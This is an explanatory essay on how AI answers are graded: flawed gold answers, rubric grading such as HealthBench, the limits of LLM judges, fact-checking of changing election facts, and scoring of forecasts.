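Comparing final answers works only if the gold answer is right, and experts sometimes get it wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on physics problems from Chandra and colleagues, who at first thought it had failed several more. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's. The one remaining failure was a problem that no model solved, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Two questions left a convention unstated, so Chandra and colleagues adjusted the marking to allow for the different conventions that models had chosen. They graded only the final numbers, so the score doesn't measure how many of the derivations were sound.

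Faulty marking is common in older physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get wrong on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed the question, the gold answer or the grader for 148 of 152 apparent failures. One automatic grader marked P/(3√6) wrong even though it equals the gold answer, √6P/18. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after the review.

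Part of that rise comes from dropping questions. Only 116 of the 202 remained, and dropping questions that a model failed raises its score even when there is good reason to drop them. Reviewers who start from apparent failures are also unlikely to notice when a model's wrong answer matches a wrong gold answer. Both effects inflate the model's score, but neither explains why the physicists found so few real errors among the cases they examined.

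A model's answer to a riddle may be marked wrong even though it is valid, which leaves no error to correct. One of the researchers behind *Puzzling-Bench*, who knows the puzzle website well, estimates that about 99% of the accepted answers are correct but about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer. The person who posted the puzzle can accept only one, so a model that finds another gets no credit.

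## What can be checked when the answer is a judgement?

A riddle may have several valid answers, but anyone can test a proposed answer against the clues. A question like "Should I move to New York?" has no such clues. The best answer for one person may be wrong for another, and two people with the same information could reasonably disagree.

*Factcheck-Bench* dropped six questions as "non-factual", a label that can cover very different requests, some with much more to check than others.

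| Kind of request | Example | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Does a courthouse wedding beforehand make the main ceremony less special? | Very little, apart from claims about what other people think |
| Recommendation | Should I move to New York? | Facts about each option, and whether the advice fits the asker's stated aims |
| Moral judgement | Is it right to let a 17-year-old refuse lifesaving treatment? | What the law says, what the treatment does, and whether the argument contradicts itself |
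| Interpretation | What does the green light mean in *The Great Gatsby*? | Whether the passages that the answer relies on are in the book |
| Creative request | Write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii | Whether the post meets the instructions, and whether its places exist |

The wedding and medical examples are adapted from real queries in *WildSEEK*. Ceron and colleagues sorted queries on sensitive subjects by topic. The most common topic was moral values and religion, which includes relationships, slightly ahead of health. Of the 539 queries on this topic that people labelled by hand, 78% needed more than a factual answer.

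*A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy* (Bolotova et al., 2022) groups questions by the kind of answer they need. *Typed-RAG* uses six of its types. Someone might ask how rent stabilisation works in New York (evidence-based), how the city compares with Chicago (comparison), which neighbourhoods are pleasant (experience), why rents are high (reason), how to find an apartment (instruction) or whether the city should freeze rents (debate). The types help a system decide what to search for. For a comparison, *Typed-RAG* searches for each aspect separately and then combines the results. But a question's type doesn't show how far anyone can check the answer. Historians may agree on why one event happened and argue for decades about why another did, though both are reason questions.

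### Facts, aims and the step between them

Suppose the asker has a job offer in New York that pays $20,000 a year more, but an apartment there would cost $2,000 a month more. A model generates the answer that the asker should move because the new salary is higher and the office is only 25 minutes from the apartment by subway.

| Part of the answer | In this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Pay, rent, commuting time | The job offer, rental listings, a subway timetable |
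| Aims | Saving money, being near family, working in the theatre | Only the asker can say |
| Inference | Higher pay and a short commute, so move | Compare the advice with the facts and the aims |

A fact-checking pipeline could confirm the commuting time, but would probably discard "you should move" because it is advice. Yet if the asker wants to save money, that advice is wrong, because the extra rent of $24,000 a year is more than the whole pay rise even before tax. If the asker wants to work in the theatre, moving might be worth the extra rent.

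The question therefore has no gold answer until someone specifies the aims, but after that an answer can be clearly wrong. A model that doesn't know the aims can ask about them or say which aims would favour moving and which would favour staying.

Other inferences are harder to test. "Moving will help your career" is a prediction about cause and effect, and no rental listing or timetable can help test it. Scholars of journalism have argued for more than a decade about whether fact-checkers should rule on claims like this.

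### The dispute over political fact-checking

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to several habits of political fact-checkers. One is giving a single verdict on a statement that contains several facts, which automated pipelines avoid by splitting statements into atomic claims. Another is rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. Uscinski and Butler argue that in both cases fact-checkers assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician's different reading of the facts as a lie.

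Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that Uscinski and Butler drew examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, generalised too far from them, and offered no figures for some of their criticisms. Amazeen's study found that fact-checkers were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answers that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases. Uscinski adds that Amazeen ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about disputed causes.

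Later evidence supports Amazeen on consistency. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles from two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact. Among 749 claims that both had checked, it found only one conflict after adjusting the ratings. Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, describes a claim that the two rated differently because they read the word "anyone" differently. Snopes took the word to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim mostly false. Evidence about the world could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about what the claim meant.

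Such close agreement makes it hard to argue that verdicts are arbitrary. But it covers only claims that both organisations chose to check, and fact-checkers probably prefer claims they think they can settle. It therefore doesn't answer Uscinski's point about predictions and causes.

Scholars still disagree about how well fact-checkers can handle judgements. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), based on observing fact-checkers at work, defends their practical methods against the charge that political debate is too value-laden to check. Fernández-Roldan and Teira (2024), in *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking*, argue that political fact-checkers currently neither reach reproducible verdicts nor hold politicians accountable, and that traditional quality journalism may serve democracy better. Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*,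 count causal claims among three deep-rooted problems for the practice. They think fact-checkers can reduce these problems by being open about the subjective parts of their work, and warn that AI tools could reproduce the same biases.

Uscinski is right that nobody can mark a prediction true or false before its outcome is known. The objection to causal claims applies only to contestable ones. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is overwhelming, while the claim that a rent freeze would make New York apartments scarcer is more open to argument. A checker could still mark an answer down for presenting the rent freeze claim as equally certain.

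### How rubric grading works

Rubric grading is the most common way to score answers that have no single correct version. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by experts, by which a person or a model grades an open-ended answer. It usually works like this:

1. Someone who knows the subject writes criteria for the question. An answer either meets a criterion or doesn't.
2. The writer gives each criterion points, positive for something a good answer should do and negative for something it should avoid.
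3. A grader reads the answer and decides on each criterion separately.
4. The score is the total for the criteria that the answer met, divided by the most points it could have earned.

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Here is an invented rubric for the New York question, applied to an answer that compares the pay with the rent and tax but then includes a promise of a happier life for the asker.

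| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the extra pay with the extra rent | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains how the choice depends on the asker's aims | +7 | No | 0 |
| Allows for tax on the extra pay | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Promises that the asker will be happier in New York | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer scores 7 out of 20, or 35%. Without the promise, it would have scored 65%. Under the rubric, it also loses points for not mentioning the asker's aims, which a fact-checking pipeline would not penalise.

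### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to conversations about health. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets it. At release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%, though both models are now old.

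The scores depend on how well GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. To test this, Arora and colleagues had physicians apply 34 general criteria to models' answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it.

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' judgements. Macro F1 averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that an answer met and those it didn't, where 1 is perfect. The physicians judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

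Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, including 30% for criteria about asking the user for more information, 26% for emergency referrals and 19% for expressing uncertainty. A model grader can't agree with every physician when they are split, so it is more useful to compare it with another physician, and GPT-4.1 does well by that standard. However, this evidence covers only the 34 general criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

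Adding up points also lets several minor strengths make up for a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* partly addresses this by giving every case 30 criteria and awarding no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold of 10. An answer could still pass the threshold without including the most important warning.

The criteria also make a score easier to interpret. In an *Irish Times* article, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, Houston (2026) reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". An answer could get that label for stating something false, leaving out a warning or giving advice that the graders disliked, and these faults call for different remedies.

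### Does a rubric only record its writers' preferences?

Critics can object that a rubric turns its writers' opinions into a standard. Suppose the writer of the New York rubric had thought the asker's aims less important and given that criterion 2 points instead of 7. The score of the answer in the table would rise from 35% to 47% (7 out of 15), while a second answer that only explained how the choice depends on the asker's aims would fall from 35% to 13%. The first answer would then win easily, although neither answer had changed.

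HealthBench's criteria involve many such choices. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the general criteria as factual, procedural or normative (concerning what an answer ought to do). By majority vote, 70% were normative. The models agreed only moderately, and one classified 91% as normative.

Supporters of rubrics can reply that published criteria are open to challenge in a way that a grader's overall impression is not. They can also argue that the HealthBench grades did not mostly reflect personal taste, because the physicians differed little in how harshly they graded overall. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, the choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Replacing some of these physicians with others from the group would probably have changed the average grades very little.

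This reply addresses only part of the objection. The physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric or how many points it should carry. Two doctors could agree that a particular answer sent someone to a clinic for a minor complaint, but disagree about whether chatbots should do that. Their agreement would show that graders can apply the rubric consistently, but not that its values are right.

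Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour accuracy, professional accountability and safety. Under one criterion, an answer fails if it gives guidance without suitable disclaimers or a referral to a professional. Models failed this criterion on 21% of analytical queries, which need interpretation or advice, and on 7% of factoid queries. These rates show how often the disclaimers were missing, but Ceron and colleagues accept that someone who puts more weight on users' autonomy might consider some of those answers better without them.

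When a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were about the same as with no uncertainty. Benchmark builders could therefore reduce disagreement a little by describing the asker's situation more fully, which the New York question also needs. The benefit would be small because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

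### Can a model grade a question that it couldn't answer?

A separate objection to LLM judges is that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question well may also be unable to recognise a good answer. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models' average accuracy on legal substance was below 40%. When another model marked the answers, its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

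Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *No Free Labels*, using 160 questions and reference answers written by financial professionals. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease starting in April 2023 affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays $3,000 upfront, then $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The total of $21,000 is spread evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A judge that didn't know this rule might accept $3,000, the amount the company actually paid in 2023.

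Experts graded 1,200 answers that six models gave to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing set of test conversations. Krumdick and colleagues then used five of the same models as judges. In one test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| What GPT-4o could consult | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
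|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged answers well only when it could answer the question itself. Consulting its own wrong answer made its judgements worse, presumably because it then favoured answers that repeated the mistake. Giving it a correct reference answer fixed most of the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

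The reference has to be right, though. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references they had deliberately altered to be wrong, the judges agreed with the experts less than they did with no reference. A reference could easily be wrong by accident. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. But experts don't have to write every reference. Answers that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as those written by experts.

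The judges are models from 2024, and newer ones would answer more of these questions correctly. The problem remains, because people who build new benchmarks look for questions that the best models still get wrong.

A more serious limitation is that Krumdick and colleagues wanted questions with unambiguous answers. They excluded the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict, and left out MT-Bench's open-ended requests, such as the one for a Hawaii blog post. Their remedy is to provide a correct reference answer, which a question of judgement doesn't have.

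A rubric can do part of the same job, but only if it contains the knowledge that the judge lacks. For example, the criterion "Says that tax will take about $7,000 of the pay rise" gives the judge a figure to check for, while "Allows for tax correctly" leaves the judge to work out the tax. The reference procedures in *How2Everything* give its judge similar help. But a judge cannot use criteria of this sort to determine whether the asker would be right to give up the money for a career in the theatre.

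Another response is to accept that judges make mistakes and correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into its estimate of how good a model is. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. The method itself is more elaborate, but a simple formula conveys the idea:

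true share of good answers = (share the judge passed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 66% of a model's answers, the true share of good ones is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. But if the model's questions are harder than those used to measure the judge, and the judge actually passes 50% of bad answers to them, the true share is 40%. The judge's error rates must therefore be measured on similar questions. An extension of the method lets these rates differ between kinds of output.

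People must decide which answers are good before the rates can be measured. If experts disagree, the correction brings the judge closer to whichever experts supplied the labels. The correction also improves only the overall estimate, and doesn't show whether the judge was right about a particular piece of advice.

### What a checker can still test

A checker can still test the premises of a judgement. Ceron and colleagues scored factuality only for factoid queries, but someone could run the same pipeline on the factual statements in an answer about moving to New York, such as those about rent and the commute. A low score would be a good reason to distrust the recommendation, though a high score would be much weaker evidence in its favour.

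A grader can also test whether an answer covers the considerations that matter, but needs a list of them made in advance. Several people with different priorities would probably produce a better list than one expert. A tax adviser, for example, might not think of the asker's elderly parents. Deciding how much emphasis each point deserves is harder, and Ceron and colleagues leave the question of what models highlight or omit for later work.

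Where people disagree, a checker can test whether the answer describes the disagreement fairly. One *WildSEEK* user asked whether being "tough on crime" works better than harm reduction, and wanted arguments for and against. A checker could find out whether each side makes the arguments that the answer attributes to it, and whether the answer presents a disputed finding as settled. An answer can also invent a controversy by giving equal space to a view that the evidence has refuted.

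Counting sources is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. For analytical queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved pages from 10,033 different websites and GPT-5.4 from only 1,338. Ceron and colleagues prefer a wider range because it exposes users to more perspectives. But hundreds of websites can repeat the same opinion, and a good review article can explain both sides of a dispute on its own.

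Finally, a checker can ask whether the evidence justifies the answer's confidence. "You will be happier in New York" claims more than anyone could know, whereas "you would have about $4,000 a year less after paying the rent, even before tax" follows from the figures. If an answer predicts something by a given date, a checker can wait and compare the prediction with what happens. This rarely works for advice about a personal decision, because someone who moves to New York never finds out how life would have gone at home.

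## How are answers tested when the facts keep changing?

A live question usually has one correct answer, which makes it easier to mark than a question of judgement, but the answer is correct only until the facts change. SimpleQA and most of its successors therefore accept only questions with stable answers. In a test that includes live questions, the gold answer can go out of date, and a search engine's index, its stored copy of the web, can lag behind the current pages. The checker may be a language model whose training ended before the change. A claim that was true when a model wrote it can also be false by the time anyone checks it.

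DIGIT, a technology news site, gives two examples of outdated answers from a BBC study. ChatGPT's answers described Rishi Sunak as still prime minister of the UK and Nicola Sturgeon as still first minister of Scotland. Both had left office, but plenty of old news articles would support either claim.

### One primary, three dates

A more recent case comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, studied chatbots' answers about elections. In early 2026, Arizona moved its primary election from 4 August to 21 July, but in mid-June Meta's chatbot, running on the Muse Spark model, still gave the old date. The researchers caught the error because they had just compiled their own answers from official sources.

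An automatic checker might have missed it. The checker's verdict depends on when the fact changed, when the model answered, and how old the checker's evidence is. The last row of the table shows the real case, and the other rows use different dates.

| Model's answer | When it answered | Date of the checker's evidence | Checker's verdict | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | December 2025 | June 2026 | False | True when given |
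| 4 August | June 2026 | December 2025 | True | False |
| 21 July | June 2026 | December 2025 | False | True |
| 4 August | June 2026 | June 2026 | False | False |

The third row is the most troubling for a benchmark, because the checker penalises a model for being better informed than the checker is.

A pipeline could avoid some of these mistakes by adding a date to each claim, just as it replaces "she" with a name. "The primary is next month" was true in June and false in August, so a checker needs to know when the model wrote it. The checker also needs evidence from that time. Officials often overwrite a web page when a rule changes, which removes the proof that an earlier answer was right. They also leave old pages online, which can make an outdated answer look right. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their websites for outdated pages and old PDFs.

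An expired answer can become correct again. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a mail ballot whose signature officials couldn't verify. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. This moved the November 2026 deadline from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th, so a voter who relied on the old rule could have been two days late. Five of the six models in the ISD study gave the old rule. Unless Arizona extends the temporary law, that rule will return, and anyone who maintains a gold answer will have to change it back.

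### FreshQA and its review dates

FreshQA, a benchmark released in 2023, was an early attempt to keep live questions in a test by updating the gold answers. Its questions fall into four kinds. The last example in the table is a FreshQA question.

| Kind of question | How long the answer lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Indefinitely | Who wrote *Hamlet*? |
| Slow-changing | Usually several years | Who is the king of Canada? |
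| Fast-changing | Usually a year or less | Which large language model has the most parameters? |
| False premise | Until the premise comes true, if it ever does | Who was the first female president of the United States? |

FreshQA lists up to ten acceptable answers for each question, along with supporting web pages and a note of when to review the answer. The question about a female president is due for review on 7 November 2028, the day of the next presidential election. A question about when the film *Metropolis* entered the public domain in Germany doesn't need review until 1 January 2047, because the copyright lasts until the end of 2046. If no review date can be predicted, the note is "occasionally" or "hardly ever".

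Some questions change type on their review date. "Where will the FIFA World Cup be hosted this year?" had a false premise in 2025, when the right response was that there would be no World Cup that year. On its review date, 1 January 2026, it became an ordinary question with the answer Canada, Mexico and the United States.

Review dates work well for elections and tournaments, but nobody can schedule a review for an unexpected resignation. FreshQA's question about who runs X Corp., the company behind the social network X, is listed for review "occasionally". After the chief executive announced her resignation in July 2025, a model that gave the new correct answer before FreshQA's builders updated theirs would have been marked wrong.

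FreshQA marks answers by two standards. The relaxed standard covers only the main answer, while the strict one also requires every other claim in the response to be accurate and current. A response that named the right prime minister but added an outdated detail about the cabinet would pass the relaxed standard and fail the strict one.

Because the gold answers change, testers must ask two models the same questions on the same day to compare them fairly. They cannot do this once a developer withdraws the older model.

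### Telling the checker the date

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests what models write about political news, combining new questions with answers marked with a date. About two thirds of its 3,135 prompts stay the same from one round to the next, and the rest concern current events. Its builders at Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, refresh roughly 500 prompts a month.

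To measure factuality, NewsBench extracts verifiable claims from each answer, as VeriScore does. It gives the checker each claim with the prompt, the full answer and the date the model generated it. The checker is an AI agent that can search the web and runs on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. It is meant to judge each claim by what people could have known on the date of the answer. In the Arizona example, a checker given the date could establish that "4 August" was correct in December if it could still find evidence of the earlier schedule.

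NewsBench also treats undecidable claims differently from VeriScore. Its human raters mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise mark it true. This makes sense for breaking news, because the web may have no page yet about something that happened an hour ago. However, it also means that fabricated claims are marked true when no evidence clearly contradicts them.

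Wilde and colleagues tested four models in May 2026, all with web search available.

| Model | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Newer models have since replaced these. The scores also combine current events with the prompts that stay the same, so they don't show how well the models handled recent changes. Elections seem to have been harder than average. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, while the average for all topics in the table is about 29%.

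The checking is less reliable than its precise scores suggest. Fact-checking experts agreed only moderately about which claims were true (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39), mostly because they differed over how strictly to read a claim, such as one that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. The automatic checker had a macro F1 of 0.69 against the experts' final labels, and it tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. When a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections, 60% were correct or involved a real ambiguity.

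Small checking errors add up in long answers. If a checker wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, and its errors were independent, about 16% of answers containing 17 true claims would fail. That alone would not explain Claude's 41% failure rate. There is more reason to doubt ChatGPT's lead, because GPT-5.5 both wrote ChatGPT's answers and helped to check them. Krumdick and colleagues found that when GPT-4o got a question wrong itself, it was worse at recognising the same mistake in others' answers. Wilde and colleagues could test for this problem by repeating the checks with a different company's model.

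### The same questions every day

NewsBench adds new questions, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same set to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from this project. Full Fact's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions covered simple facts as well as contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

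They used five criteria:

- factuality, meaning whether the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence;
- transparency, which includes citing good sources and admitting uncertainty;
- timeliness, meaning whether the answer is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be old;
- consistency, meaning whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and however someone words the question;
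- civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information about democratic questions.

Full Fact found many of the answers reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or didn't account for a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They didn't attribute claims to sources consistently. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

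Timeliness and consistency can conflict. If a benefit rises on 6 April, a chatbot that gives the same figure on 5 April and 7 April is consistent but wrong on at least one of those days. A fair grader would compare each answer with the correct answer for that day, and count a change as inconsistent only if the facts had stayed the same.

Asking daily also helps identify the kind of error. A chatbot that keeps giving the old figure for two weeks after a change is probably relying on old evidence or on its training. One that alternates between the old and new figures has probably found both and picks between them unpredictably. A single test can't distinguish these cases. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the error, while a daily test over ten weeks would almost certainly catch it.

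Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about those items.

### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Election rules are a demanding test because they differ from place to place and change between elections, and because a mistake can cause someone to lose their vote. For the ISD study, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten US states. They asked six models all of these questions in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. A language model first compared the answers to the ordinary questions with the gold answers, and seven analysts then coded them by hand.

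In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong for other reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, the average fell to 55%, mainly because more answers left something out.

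All the models in the ISD study could search the web. Haas and colleagues found that search made performance nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified, whose answers don't change. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the ISD study also required complete answers, but its results show that access to a search engine isn't enough to settle questions about changing rules. The models sometimes cited no sources and may not have searched at all, and only a third of those answers were complete.

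The errors seem to have had different causes in different states. In Arizona, the six models' scores were fairly close together and the best was only 70%, which De la Fuente and colleagues take as a sign that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which points to differences between the models. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling had ended the rule that let officials reject a mail ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or incorrect, but all six models still gave the old rule in at least one language.

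Asking about a rule directly can make a model look better informed than it is. In Utah, voters are supposed to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained the signature check.

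The study is limited because De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where recent changes made errors more likely, and ran each question only once. The leading questions instead tested whether models would endorse false claims about elections. Models refuted these claims in 91% of English answers and endorsed them in about 1%, probably because journalists had already covered many of the claims extensively.

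Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, ran a much larger study closer to the election. It covered 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 election races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). NPR, the American public radio network, reported the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to a summary of NPR's article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

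A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones.

These figures are close to ISD's, but they don't all measure the same thing. ISD found fault with 36% of Claude's English answers, counting incomplete ones, whereas IFPG's one in three covers only wrong or outdated information. The best comparison is between the overall rates for outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in ISD's English sample and 13.9% in IFPG's, although the two studies used different questions and different services.

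Anthropic responded that IFPG had collected some of Claude's answers through an API, the interface for software developers, so some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar. ISD, which used APIs for five of its six models, acknowledges the same weakness. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI objected to a separate NPR experiment that had pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, calling it "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT".

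OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now used voting data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. ISD collected its answers in June, so its results may not fully reflect this change.

AI services can also handle changing rules by directing voters to the official source, which should still be useful if the answer goes out of date. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that they did this less than half the time in nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026.

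### Forecasts

Some live questions have no answer yet. Bot Mutiny notes that when IFPG asked who was winning a race, all seven services commonly cited prediction markets, where people bet on the result. A checker can immediately confirm that a market gave a candidate a 60% chance on a particular day, but can't judge whether that was a good forecast until the outcome is known.

A forecast can be graded only if the test's builder decides in advance what counts as the event, the date by which it must happen and which source will settle it. "Will the governor do well?" is too vague to grade, so the builder could instead ask, "Will the state's certified results show that the governor won re-election?" The builder also needs a rule for a postponed or cancelled vote.

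A common way to mark probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the model gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

Suppose one chatbot gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning and another gives 60%. If the candidate wins, the chatbots score 0.04 and 0.16, so the first looks better. If the candidate loses, they score 0.64 and 0.36. If candidates in this position really win 60% of the time, the first chatbot will average 0.28 over many races and the second 0.24. The more accurate chatbot therefore gets the better average, even though it does worse in most races. A single result reveals little about the quality of a forecast, so a useful test needs many results.

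A forecast made the night before an election is easier than one made months earlier, so a fair comparison uses forecasts made on the same day. Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but a model that can search the web may find the result. Turning off search helps only if the event happened after the model's training data ends. Using future events avoids both problems, but developers may replace a model before its forecasts about next year can be checked.

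### The cost of checking every day

Human checking takes so much time that tests with fresh answers stay small. Suppose Full Fact's staff marked five chatbots' answers to 22 questions every day for ten weeks, spending five minutes on each answer. Marking all 7,700 answers would take about 640 hours. At £25 an hour, that would cost roughly £16,000, not including the cost of writing and updating the gold answers.

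On the same assumption, repeating the hand-coded part of the ISD study daily would require 19 people working full-time to read 1,800 answers a day. Reading all of IFPG's answers once would take one person more than six years. A study of that size almost certainly has to use software for most of the reading or check only a sample.

Even a single round of checking can require a large organisation. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) drew on journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They reviewed just over 3,000 answers about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

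Builders could save much of this effort by re-checking only what has changed. Software can monitor the official page behind each gold answer and alert a person when the text changes. It can also flag the days when a chatbot's answer differs from the day before, so that nobody has to read the same answer 70 times. Monitoring pages would suit national rules better than local ones, because someone would first have to find the right page for each jurisdiction. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026).

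Democracy Works already collects this kind of information, but ChatGPT now uses its data. If a benchmark took its gold answers from the same data and Democracy Works had recorded a deadline incorrectly, ChatGPT could repeat the error and the benchmark would mark the answer correct.

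## How should a model be scored when the information is private or unknown?

The answer to a live question is usually on a public web page, even if the page keeps changing. Some questions have no such page, and the best response depends on why.

| Why no page has the answer | Example | Who could supply what is missing | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user or an organisation knows it | What was our unpublished revenue last quarter? | The company's accountants | Ask for the accounts, or say that the figure isn't public |
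| Nobody knows it | Are we alone in the universe? | Nobody yet | Say so, and describe the evidence |
| The question omits a detail | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | The asker | Ask what the dog weighs |

If a model answers the revenue question with "£4.2 million", it may be right, but no outside checker could confirm it.

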